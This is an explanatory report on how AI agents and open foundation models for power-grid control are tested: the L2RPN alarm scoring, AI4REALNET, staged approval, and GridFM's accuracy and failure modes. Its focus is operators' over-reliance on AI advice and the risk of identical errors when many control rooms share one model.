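Agents improved from one competition to the next but remained far from perfect. Marot (slides, April 2022) concluded that network companies would not let such agents run a grid alone, and that operators would not trust them. RTE's researchers also worried that operators would trust AI too much. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) lists over-reliance and loss of skill among the most damaging pitfalls for control rooms. An agent that flags the situations it can't handle might help with both problems, because operators would know when to take over and could worry less the rest of the time.

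An agent could avoid missing failures simply by sounding the alarm constantly, so the 2021 rules limit alarms. Each alarm uses one point from an attention budget, which recovers by 1.5 points a day up to a maximum of three. An agent that has no points left must wait 16 hours before sending another alarm. The agent also has to name one of three areas of the grid as the source of the trouble.

The ideal alarm comes 35 minutes before the failure, which would give an operator time to study the problem. Alarms in the last 10 minutes come too late to count, and alarms more than an hour ahead are too vague. For an alarm sent t minutes before a failure, the published formula is 100 × (1 − |35 − t|/25). The scores that Marot and colleagues report do not fit it, but they do fit a version with the fraction squared:

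100 × (1 − (|35 − t|/25)²)

An alarm that names the wrong area scores two-thirds of this. A failure without a valid alarm scores −200, and a scenario without a failure scores 100. The alarm score makes up 30% of the total and the operational score 70%.

Suppose the grid fails at 18:00 and the agent had two points in its budget at noon. The squared formula gives these results:

| What the agent does | Alarm score |
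|---|---|
| Warns at 17:25 and names the right area | 100 |
| Warns at 17:40 and names the right area | 64 |
| Warns at 17:40 and names the wrong area | 43 |
| Warns at 17:55 | −200 |
| Sends needless alarms at 12:00 and 13:00, then cannot afford one at 17:25 | −200 |
| Sends the same needless alarms but prevents the failure | 100 |

In the fifth row, the budget has recovered to only about 0.3 points by 17:25. The last row shows a gap in the rules. The agent is penalized for needless alarms only if a failure follows while its budget is low, but an operator who has twice dropped other work for needless alarms may be slower to respond to the third. The formula also deducts one point for every alarm, whether on a quiet night or during a storm.

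### How the best agents did

The competition attracted 100 participants. The organisers tested the agents on 24 week-long scenarios, and the best two, which entered as Xd_silly and SupremaciaChina, did as follows:

| | Xd_silly | SupremaciaChina |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | 57.45 | 47.63 |
| Weeks completed without a failure | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Failures with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
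| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |

With each agent, the grid blacked out in a third of the weeks. No network company could accept that rate, although the opponent made these weeks much harder than normal ones. The agents also date from 2021, so their failure rates are a poor guide to what a current agent could do.

The warnings were less useful than the table suggests. Judging by the individual scores, only one of the nine valid alarms named the right area. At 0.63 alarms a day, Xd_silly must have sent roughly 80 during the test, but only five of its failures had a valid alarm. Some of the other alarms may have marked real dangers that the agent then escaped, but an operator would have responded to many alarms and found that the agent coped.

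Xd_silly's other three failures are the most worrying for over-reliance, because the alarm came just 10 minutes before the collapse. An operator who had learned to leave the grid to the agent until it called for help would have had almost no time to act, without having followed what was happening. This would be an error of omission like those in Ohio in 2003, except that the alarm would be late instead of silent.

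Late alarms often followed the loss of an important high-voltage line. A human operator who kept to the n−1 rule would have tried to prepare for that loss. Xd_silly planned up to four steps (20 minutes) ahead and raised an alarm only if it found no sequence of actions that would clear an overload. This spared the operator many false alarms, but the agent did not plan for future attacks.

SupremaciaChina relied more on fixed rules and reacted to overloads as they appeared. In one January scenario, it sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the failure and ran out of alarm budget. It then made a long series of switching actions, apparently without a plan, that took the grid far from its normal layout. Xd_silly survived the same attack and kept the grid running until 19 steps before the end of the week. It had saved enough budget to warn the operator 20 minutes before it failed.

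Marot and colleagues also tested whether a simple rule could produce good alarms. The rule sent an alarm whenever one line was out of service and another was overloaded. They attached it to two agents, one that never acted and one that searched hard for remedies, and ran each on 24 month-long scenarios. Neither agent completed any of them. The rule gave a valid warning in 14 scenarios for the passive agent but only 10 for the searching agent. When they added a check on what the loss of each vulnerable line would do, the figures rose to 21 and 13.

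The capable agent's failures were harder to warn about because it solved the obvious problems, which made many alarms false, and failed for subtler reasons. If this holds for recommenders in general, improving a tool could also make its remaining errors harder for operators to anticipate. This inference extends a result about software to people, but it fits Bainbridge's argument that automation leaves humans with the difficult cases.

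The researchers concluded that neither agent was trustworthy enough yet, because their alarms were too imprecise about time and place and not adapted well enough to the operator's limited attention.

### Later competitions

In 2023 RTE and the Île-de-France region ran a larger competition on all 118 substations, with a mix of power stations meant to resemble France's in 2035. *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by Artelys, the French software firm that won, reports that agents now had to send an alert if they expected to be unable to handle a line failure in the next hour. Previously, they had to guess when a random attack would come. The new task is similar to contingency analysis, so operators should find it familiar, and they could act on an alert before anything failed.

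The warnings decided the result. In the Grid2Op (2023) scoring code, grid operation counts for 60% of the score, warnings for 25% and the use of renewable power for 15%.

| Agent | Total | Operation | Renewables | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 64.96 | 61.52 | 85.1 | 61.13 |
| Second place | 64.11 | 61.93 | 98.1 | 48.97 |
| Third place | 60.82 | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 |

The second agent ran the grid slightly better and wasted less renewable power, but lost because it was worse at predicting its own failures. Because the organisers scored warnings as well as grid operation, competitors had an incentive to improve their agents' warnings.

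Another part of the competition tested how well agents adapt. Artelys had trained its agent on a simple simulator. On a more realistic one, the agent's score, excluding warnings, fell from 66.24 to 61.74, and further training raised it to 63.29. The fall of about 7% is modest, but a real grid could differ from either simulator much more than they differ from each other. Staff from Elia Group and TenneT gave talks on that gap at a session on the competitions at TU Delft in September 2023.

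TU Delft also held an edition that year. According to CodaLab's *L2RPN Delft 2023* (2023), teams could develop their agents on one set of scenarios all summer. The organisers ran each final agent only once on a private set, so teams could not keep adjusting an agent until it fit the test. The environment then stayed open so that later teams could compare themselves with the winners.

More recent benchmarks apply similar ideas to language-model assistants. *RestoreBench* (2026) gives the assistants grid models for which the power-flow calculation finds no solution, a problem for which an operator would usually call an engineer. It measures how often they repair the model within its electrical limits, how long they take and what each case costs. The contingency-analysis benchmark by Mylonas and colleagues provides for a sealed mode, which hides the answers and the scoring program, and a stress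 mode, which repeats a test with altered scenarios or wording. The stress mode is particularly relevant to control rooms because an operator may phrase the same question differently at three in the morning, and an assistant that then gives a different answer is unreliable even if its average score is high.

### AI4REALNET: testing under attack

AI4REALNET is a European research project of about €4 million that runs from October 2023 to March 2027 and covers electricity, railways and air traffic control. RTE and TenneT are partners. Its evaluation protocol has 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a progress report to September 2025 published by CORDIS, the EU's research information service. The indicators cover more than a competition score does. They measure technical performance and reliability, but also trust, usability and how well people and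 AI work together.

The project uses perturbation agents, programs that simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures, to test how an AI system behaves under these conditions. It measures robustness, which is how well the system maintains its performance during a disturbance, and resilience, which is how well it recovers afterwards. Suppose one system's score falls from 80 to 70 when someone falsifies its measurements, and stays there, while another's falls to 50 but returns to 80 within half an hour. The first system is more robust and the second is more resilient. An operator would need to check the first more closely for the rest of the shift, but take over from the second immediately for a short time.

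The project is also developing software that predicts when an agent will fail. *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026), a presentation of the project's open software platform, lists this as an alarm function separate from the agents. A separate monitor has an advantage over an agent that judges itself, because a fault in the agent's reasoning need not affect the monitor. But if both learn from the same simulated data, they may miss the same problems. The partners planned to combine the components on a computer at RTE in April 2026.

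The protocol sets out how to measure workload, trust and user experience in tests with people. Viebahn and colleagues appear to have published the only results from working grid operators. They evaluated GridOptions with its eight users at TenneT but gave them no bad advice to reject. They suggest that people who trust AI less might check it more and that a stressful situation might produce different results, but both ideas still need testing.

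The protocol may overlook over-reliance if it treats higher trust as a better result. An operator who trusts an unreliable tool more after using it has become less safe, so evaluators need to read a trust rating alongside the two reliance fractions. A feature of the project's design framework, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues call mirroring, could help by showing people patterns in their own behaviour so that they notice their biases. For example, the software could show an operator that they had accepted the last 50 recommendations without opening the detailed flows.

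### Staged approval inside a company

A competition produces a ranking, and somebody always wins. A network company has to decide whether even the best tool is good enough for its own grid, and it must be able to say no. Vogt, Brosinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy artificial intelligence in grid control*, a proposal published by CIGRE, divide this decision into three stages:

- **Requirements:** the company specifies what the system must do.
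- **Offline development:** engineers build and test it away from the live grid.
- **Supervised online operation:** the system works on the real grid while people watch it.

Each stage ends with criteria that must be met before the next can begin. The proposal's worked example is an AI system that chooses settings for protective relays. A bad setting could disconnect a healthy line or leave a faulty one connected.

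The German TSO 50Hertz is taking part in a project with a similar aim. Fraunhofer IOSB-AST's *ODAL* describes plans to build assistance functions into the company's control system and test them in a virtual environment, using automatically generated stress tests. Such tests can use the company's real grid layout, procedures and data, which a public competition cannot. But outsiders cannot repeat them, and managers who have already paid for a tool may be reluctant to conclude that it doesn't work well enough.

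Another weakness of supervised operation is that it relies on the supervisors to notice errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the supervising operators reject 40% of those, the rate at which people given no explanations overrode wrong advice in the non-grid experiment described earlier. The company's records would then show 20 errors, an error rate of 2% instead of 5%. Over-reliance during the trial would make the tool look safer than it is and could help it pass. To avoid this, engineers who had not seen the operators' decisions could recheck a random sample of the recommendations.

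### Why one approval is not enough

A tool can also get worse after a company approves it, for example if the company adds lines, large batteries change the flows or a sensor starts to drift. VSL, the Dutch measurement institute, argues that the traditional approach of checking software once is insufficient for AI on a changing grid. *A Test and Validation Framework for Grid Data Analytics* (Kok, van den Brom and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from VSL, TU Delft and the Dutch distribution company Alliander, proposes a common framework for testing these tools and applies it to congestion forecasts. The framework covers the quality of the input data, the uncertainty of the results and how the model behaves when conditions change.

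Repeated checks need enough cases to detect a change. Suppose a recommender was wrong 5% of the time at approval. Engineers recheck 100 recommendations every month and investigate if they find 10 or more errors. If nothing has changed, they will investigate needlessly in about 3% of months. If the error rate has doubled to 10%, they have a 55% chance of noticing in the first month and about an 80% chance within two. Until they notice, operators would be relying on the tool as if it were still wrong only 5% of the time.

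A forecast that is 30 megawatts too low does no harm on a lightly loaded line but could hide an overload on a busy one. Alliander has therefore worked on judging forecasts by simulating the congestion management that follows from them, according to the programme of a November workshop held by GridData, the European project behind the framework. This comes closer to what operators need to know, but the simulation still depends on assumptions about how operators will respond to a forecast.

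### From an agent's score to an operator's decisions

Public tests are a good way to find an agent's weaknesses. L2RPN exposed late alarms, wrong locations and aimless switching before any of the agents reached a control room. A network company could use such findings in training to show operators the conditions in which a tool fails. Because every agent faces the same scenarios, outsiders can also check a supplier's claim that a new version is better.

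But a better agent does not guarantee better decisions. In the earlier illustration, which uses invented numbers, an operator who checked all 1,000 recommendations caught 80% of the 50 errors and let 10 through. If a better tool makes only 20 errors but the operator trusts it and checks nothing, all 20 get through. The better tool would win any competition, yet the control room would let through twice as many errors. The operator would need to check only about 63% of the better tool's recommendations to match the old result, but a competition cannot measure whether operators would do so.

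Artelys thinks the interface between operator and software is probably the most crucial problem to solve before operators can use such agents. RTE could study it with material it already has. Researchers could take the eight scenarios that Xd_silly failed, start each one 90 minutes before the failure and put a real operator in charge, with the agent's proposals and alarms on the screen. The operator would get a valid warning in five scenarios, usually about the wrong area, and would have to notice the danger without timely help in the other three. If operators wrote down their own plan before seeing each proposal, the researchers could calculate both reliance fractions. The eight sessions would take each operator 12 hours, plus training on an unfamiliar grid.

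## Open grid models: GridFM, AINETUS and AI.Grids

RTE's competitions let outsiders compare agents on a public simulator. Outsiders can also run, test and change an open model themselves, because its developer publishes the trained weights (the numbers a model learns in training) under a licence that allows this. The code and training data may be public too. If operators over-rely on AI partly because they don't know where it fails, open models might help, since anyone can look for failures and outsiders have already found some. But there is no direct evidence that openness changes how grid operators use AI advice, and a model shared by many control rooms could give them all the same wrong answer.

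### Three projects at different stages

GridFM is a project to build a foundation model for power grids, a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. LF Energy, the energy branch of the non-profit Linux Foundation, hosts the project. IBM, the Canadian power company Hydro-Québec and several universities developed the current model. *GENCO* (Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

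AINETUS, the software platform of the AI4REALNET project, is a set of tools for assisting operators, not a single model. Bessa lists agents that recommend grid actions, functions that warn when an agent may fail, and a screen that shows the recommendations next to current risks and past events. According to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, LF Energy has accepted the project, so no single organisation will own it.

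On 3 June 2026, 48 European organisations, including 12 TSOs and six distribution companies, signed an agreement to develop AI models for electricity networks under the AI.Grids programme (Balkan Green Energy News, 2026). CRESYM, a European research association, coordinates the programme, which will start with power-flow calculations and forecasts of generation and demand.

| | GridFM | AINETUS | AI.Grids |
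|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public | None listed | None yet |
| Code | Public (Apache 2.0 licence) | Public (MPL-2.0 licence) | First release planned for early 2027 |
| Data | 4 million solved cases on eight grids | Simulated grids | Members are assembling real and synthetic data |
| Governance | LF Energy | LF Energy | CRESYM and the members |
| What it can do today | Fast approximate grid calculations | Recommend actions in simulation | Nothing yet |
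| Reported control-room use | None | None | None |

The members of AI.Grids have agreed to open-source development. But Antonello Monti, one of the three researchers who proposed the programme, writes that the first software will go to participating organisations, so it is unclear how much outsiders will be able to test.

Open-source software can be used in control rooms. TenneT's ReFlow platform for security calculations uses PowSyBl, a conventional open-source grid program, and TenneT had it in production within five months, according to DataCentreNews UK. LF Energy's Early Adoption stage requires production use by at least two independent users, so a network company could use that label as a quick check on how much real use a project has had.

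### How GridFM learns power flows

To calculate power flows, conventional software starts from a guess at the voltages and corrects it until power balances everywhere. GridFM's model, GENCO, learns from such solutions to estimate the voltages itself, and it can process many cases at once:

1. A data generator varies the demand, line properties and outages on a model of a grid, and conventional software solves each case.
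2. GENCO receives the known values for each case, with the unknown voltages left blank.
3. It estimates the voltages, and fixed physical equations convert them into line flows.
4. A further calculation finds how far power is from balancing at each bus. GENCO uses these imbalances to improve its estimate, and repeats this several times.
5. Training adjusts the weights to bring the final voltages closer to the conventional answer and to shrink the imbalances. Imbalances in later estimates count more than those in early ones.

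The project's training software also supports a method closer to how language models learn. According to *gridfm-datakit-v1* (2025), the software hides some of the values in a grid state and trains a model to fill them in, penalizing it for breaking the power-balance equations.

The main measure of error is the imbalance that remains, which engineers call the power-balance residual. Leaving aside small losses in equipment at the bus itself, it is:

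residual = (generation − demand) − power leaving over the lines

Suppose a town uses 120 megawatts and its own power station produces 50, so 70 must arrive over the lines. If the predicted voltages imply that only 67 arrive, the residual is (50 − 120) − (−67) = −3, an error of 3 megawatts. Researchers usually report the average size of this error over all buses and cases.

Anyone can calculate the residual without knowing the right answer, so it is a useful warning sign. But like any power-flow check, it cannot reveal errors in the model's input data, such as a tripped line still listed as in service.

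### How accurate it is

Puech and colleagues compared GENCO with a conventional shortcut, the DC method, which is fast but ignores reactive power and differences in voltage level. The figures are average residuals in megawatts:

| Test | GENCO | DC method |
|---|---|---|
| 118-bus grid, with no training on it | 11.07 | 2.30 |
| The same grid, after training on 1,000 solved cases | 1.93 | 2.30 |
| The same grid, after 10,000 cases | 0.27 | 2.30 |
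| Hydro-Québec's grid, after 15,000 real cases | 3.36 | 2.90 |

GENCO therefore performed much worse on an unfamiliar grid than a simple method that engineers already have, and it needed data from that grid to outperform the method. The Hydro-Québec test is the best evidence of how the model would perform in practice because it used the company's recorded measurements. In that test, GENCO came close to the DC method but did not match it.

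Unlike the DC method, GENCO predicts voltages, so it could be useful for voltage problems like the one in Spain in 2025. It was also 28 to 29 times faster than a full conventional calculation on grids of 2,000 and 10,000 buses. According to the magazine POWER, Hendrik Hamann, a Brookhaven National Laboratory scientist who works on GridFM, told a US energy summit that operators evaluate only a handful of the possible scenarios. With a faster model, they could examine many more.

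Averages can also hide dangerous errors. On one benchmark, GENCO's mean residual was below 1% of the average power at a bus, but its worst residuals were often several times the average power. An operator who had heard only the mean would have little reason to expect errors that large.

### Do unknown limits cause over-reliance?

The Linux Foundation's *Unlocking AI's Potential for the Energy Transition Through Open Source* (2025) calls open source essential for AI in power systems. The narrower argument that it would reduce over-reliance needs three premises:

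- Operators trust a tool too much partly because they don't know its limits.
- Outsiders can find those limits if the model is open.
- The findings reach the operator when a decision has to be made.

Some evidence supports the claim about unknown limits. FirstEnergy's operators relied on their alarms in 2003 because they did not know the alarms had failed. In PNNL's experiment, grid experts who had studied a program's errors became better at predicting when it would be wrong. But the expert who tried ACAT also didn't know how reliable it was, and he didn't trust it enough to follow it blindly. People who don't know a tool's limits can trust it too much or too little.

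Openness could remove at most one cause of over-reliance, which is that operators don't know a model's limits. Other causes, such as time pressure, would remain. An operator with six alarms waiting may know that a recommender does badly after a substation outage and still have no time to check its answer.

### What outsiders found

The evidence that outsiders can find a model's limits is much stronger. In *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow*, Jolotia and Pareek (2026) of the Indian Institute of Technology Roorkee tested GENCO and two other open models, LUMINA and GridSFM. They did not develop any of the three. GridSFM is separate from GridFM despite the similar name. Microsoft released GridSFM in May 2026 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, according to the model's page, *Grid Small Foundation Model (GridSFM)* (2026).

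The first tests used altered versions of grids that the models had trained on. For a version of GENCO trained for the 118-bus grid, removing lines raised the error by up to 5.5 times near the change, while adding a line raised it by up to 20 times. The model still did better than the DC method. Extra training data reduced the error on the original grid, but on the changed grid the improvement stopped at about 10,000 cases.

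Additions are harder because they can force the model to extrapolate. Suppose two identical lines connect a power station to a city, and each training case includes one or both of them. A third line takes the grid outside the range of those cases. Network companies regularly build new lines, but Jolotia and Pareek know of no earlier test of such a model on added equipment.

The researchers also made some lines in the grid model longer, which has an effect similar to wrong line data or a weak link between regions. At the original length, GENCO's voltage angles were 7.6 times more accurate than the DC method's. At about five times the length, the two were equally accurate, and at ten times, GENCO's error was more than twice the DC method's. LUMINA gave the same answer at every length because its inputs do not include a line's electrical properties. Its power imbalance also stayed at 136 megawatts,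 so monitoring the imbalance would not have revealed the growing error.

GridSFM shows why it helps when outsiders choose their own measures. When the researchers added a short, heavily loaded line to a 2,000-bus grid, following the model's advice would have pushed nearby generators far beyond their reactive-power limits. The average violation rose from 23% to 482% of a generator's permitted range. The error in generation cost, the measure GridSFM's developers had reported, stayed at 1.1%.

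The models also returned results when no valid solution existed. Above a certain demand, a grid has no stable solution that respects its limits. GridSFM still proposed generator settings at 10% above that point, and for 40% of these proposals a conventional power-flow calculation could not find a solution. An unsolved case is a useful warning, which operators could lose if a model always returns a result. Puech and colleagues see an advantage in GENCO's ability to estimate the state of a grid when the standard method fails. In their tests, its error was only about 10% higher in such cases, but an operator should still be told that the standard method failed.

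Openness made these tests possible but does not guarantee that anyone will run them. In *Graph Machine Learning*, Sadric, Pütz and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 800 papers on a family of methods that includes GENCO's. They found that open datasets and standard benchmarks were scarce and that many results were hard to reproduce.

### From a published fault to an operator's screen

There appears to be no evidence that information about published faults reaches operators when they make decisions. Jolotia and Pareek published their results in a technical paper, which an operator with 15 minutes to relieve an overload will not read. Someone at the network company would have to find the paper, work out which faults apply to the company's version of the model, and cover them in training or an on-screen warning.

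Some warnings would be easy to automate. If a company connects a new line, the software could compare the current grid with the layouts in the training data and warn the operator that the line is not in them. It could also display the residual. GENCO's residual grew by a factor of 100 to 1,000 as demand approached the grid's limit, so displaying it would have given a clear sign of trouble. Puech and colleagues propose using residuals and violated limits to select critical cases for conventional software to recalculate. This would not depend on the operator remembering a fault, although it could miss errors like LUMINA's.

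Researchers could test this argument in a simulator. Three groups of operators would use the same recommender with the same planted errors. The first group would receive no information about the model, the second would learn only that it was open and that a community had reviewed it, and the third would see any published fault relevant to the case they were handling. If the third group rejected more bad advice than the first without rejecting more good advice, openness would have helped. If the second group accepted more bad advice than the first, the label would be dangerous.

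### Reasons to doubt openness as a remedy

A community's approval may well raise trust, because many developers intend it to. Monti expects open development to foster trust in AI.Grids. POWER describes a Siemens Energy project to build an open-source prototype that recommends switching actions, partly to earn operators' trust. Seeking that trust is reasonable if the tool deserves it. But if operators take "open" to mean "checked", they may check less themselves, even though nobody has tested the model on a grid like theirs.

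Few people may inspect a model. On 27 November 2026, GridFM's training software had 113 stars (a kind of bookmark) and 42 copies made by other users on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GridFM*. Neither figure measures how many people had looked for faults. Even heavy use does not guarantee that faults will be found quickly. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the open-source encryption software OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years while much of the web depended on it.

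An independent audit would be more reliable than waiting for volunteers. A group of network companies could pay a laboratory to repeat Jolotia and Pareek's tests on every new version and publish the results. The supplier of a closed model could also allow such an audit, but auditors of an open model don't need the supplier's permission, and anyone who doubts their results can repeat the tests.

Confidential data are a harder problem. *Synergies between Federated Foundation Models and Smart Power Grids* (Hosseinalipour, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that regulation, competition and privacy often prevent companies from sharing raw grid data. Outsiders therefore test the public model on public grids, while a control room would use a version that the company has trained further on its own data. That training may have removed some of the public model's faults and introduced new ones.

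Hosseinalipour and colleagues propose federated learning, in which each company trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends only the changes in the weights to a central server. The server combines the changes and returns an improved model. The model can then learn from confidential data, but outsiders still can't test it on the confidential grid. Companies could solve this more directly by running the public tests on their private versions and publishing the error rates without the grid data.

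Attackers can study an open model too. With the weights, they could privately test millions of grid states until they found one in which the model misses an overload. They would then have to wait for that state to occur or falsify the company's measurements to imitate it. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examines attacks that cause $100 billion in damage and finds no single narrow technical bottleneck that prevents them. The main constraint appears to be attackers' operational capability. This suggests keeping one model's weights secret would do little to prevent an attack on that scale, but it doesn't settle whether open weights would make smaller attacks easier. Recalculating critical cases with conventional software would give some protection if the measurements are genuine.

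Finally, perhaps nobody is obliged to maintain this software. Both the Apache and Mozilla licences provide software without a warranty, so they don't require volunteers to act on fault reports. EU funding for AI4REALNET ends in March 2027. LF Energy's framework is supposed to keep AINETUS maintained after that, and Bessa says the partners want to continue, but that intention doesn't bind them. GridFM's training software looked active in late November 2026, with a change on the 25th, but had 31 open issues.

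A network company can pay a supplier to maintain an open model, and if that supplier does poor work or goes out of business, another can take over the same code and weights. With a closed model, the company may have to accept the supplier's repair schedule or replace the whole tool. Openness therefore reduces dependence on one supplier, but only if the company has the money and staff to switch.

### Shared fault reports

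Companies that use the same model can also learn from one another's errors. Suppose a rare grid condition makes the model fail, and each company meets it once every three years on average. If their cases were independent, a group of 12 companies, the number of TSOs in AI.Grids, would see the first failure after about three months on average. If someone recognised the fault and reported it, the other 11 could add a warning before they met it themselves.

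This may be the best argument for open models as a protection against over-reliance. It requires only operators who notice errors and companies willing to admit them, not thousands of volunteers reading code. A closed supplier could also collect reports from its customers, but it would have a commercial reason to keep them private. Companies might also hesitate to report faults if regulators or lawyers could use the reports against them.

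### RAND's simulation of AI spreading through a grid

In *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a RAND working paper, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) simulated what might happen as AI spreads through a grid. They found that performance could fall as more players gained AI. These players, which they call operators, represent companies that generate power or buy it for consumers, not control-room staff.

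The players took turns changing how much they produced or consumed. Each tried to improve its own result, but all lost if supply and demand did not match. A player with AI could consider every possible action, while a player without it could consider only small changes from its current position. The researchers ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds each, with one to 12 AI users among the generators and the same number among the buyers.

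With few AI users, overall performance rose slowly and remained close to the best level. With more AI users, it rose faster, but a growing number of simulations then fell into a much worse state and stayed there. On the researchers' scale, where zero is roughly the best possible score, the good runs with few AI users ended at about −15,000 on average, and the bad state was around −4.5 million.

Part of the explanation is how players chose their actions. The chance of choosing an action was proportional to e^(T × payoff), where a higher T means a stronger preference for the best action, so players usually chose well but occasionally chose poorly. Suppose T × payoff is 5 for the best action and 0 for a poor one. With one poor alternative, the player chooses it 0.7% of the time. With ten equally poor alternatives, the player chooses one of them 6.3% of the time. A wider range of options therefore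 gives players more chances to go wrong. It also allows larger mistakes, which the next player may be unable to correct, while players limited to small changes made only small mistakes.

Spreading AI evenly, as open models might, would not have solved the problem in RAND's simulations. In a baseline simulation where every player could consider every action, many runs also fell into the bad state. RAND's summary for general readers might suggest that equal access would help, because it says that players without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves, but in the working paper those players are a stabilising influence.

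When the researchers limited AI users to small changes but left their other advantages in place, the fall did not occur. Performance settled at about −970,000, far better than the bad state but well short of the best runs. AI that only made decisions faster, kept players connected or helped them choose the best action more often did not cause the fall. A network company could similarly limit how much of the grid a recommender may propose to change at once.

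The simulation is weak evidence about real grids. It has no overloaded lines or cascades, and a real tool would not necessarily choose among poor options at random. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the earlier model they started from, and they warn that other algorithms may behave differently. The simulation also provides no evidence about over-reliance, because no person in it receives advice and decides whether to follow it. RAND recommends that companies first test AI in protected trial environments and report where they use it. Both steps would be sensible even if the simulation turned out to be wrong.

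### Three control rooms with the same model

A shared model creates a simpler risk that does not depend on RAND's assumptions. Suppose three neighbouring control rooms face the same situation, and each has a tool that is wrong in 2% of cases. If the tools' errors are independent, all three are wrong at once in 0.0008% of cases (0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02). If the tools are identical and receive the same data, all three are wrong in 2% of cases, which is 2,500 times as often.

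| Control rooms with wrong advice | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.12% | 98% |
| One | 5.76% | 0% |
| Two | 0.12% | 0% |
| All three | 0.0008% | 2% |

The average number of errors is the same in both columns. With identical tools, there are fewer occasions when at least one control room gets bad advice. But when one does, its neighbours get the same bad advice and are less likely to notice. In 2003, AEP and PJM called FirstEnergy because their own equipment showed problems that FirstEnergy's alarms did not. If all three had depended on the same faulty software, AEP and PJM might not have called.

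Real tools would fall somewhere between the two columns. Even if only half of each tool's errors were shared, all three would be wrong together in about 1% of cases, still more than 1,000 times the figure for independent errors. Tools from different suppliers may also share errors, for example because they use the same weather forecast or were trained on similar data. Using different models would not protect against a false measurement that all the control rooms receive.

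Closed models carry the same risk if one supplier dominates the market, because the risk comes from many operators using the same model. Openness may encourage this, because a free model is easy to adopt and adapt. Monti writes that AI.Grids will evaluate alternatives to GridFM, which could give Europe a second model with different weaknesses. But a project page from ICIA, a research institute in Romania, says that the programme will draw on existing platforms like GridFM. Reusing GridFM's software would save work, but reusing its training data or weights could carry over its errors.

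The members of AI.Grids could measure the overlap in errors before choosing a model. They could run GridFM's model and their own on the same 10,000 cases, using conventional software to get the right answers. If each model were wrong in 200 cases and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about four cases. If both were wrong in 100, a control room that used one model to check the other would miss half of the checked model's errors.
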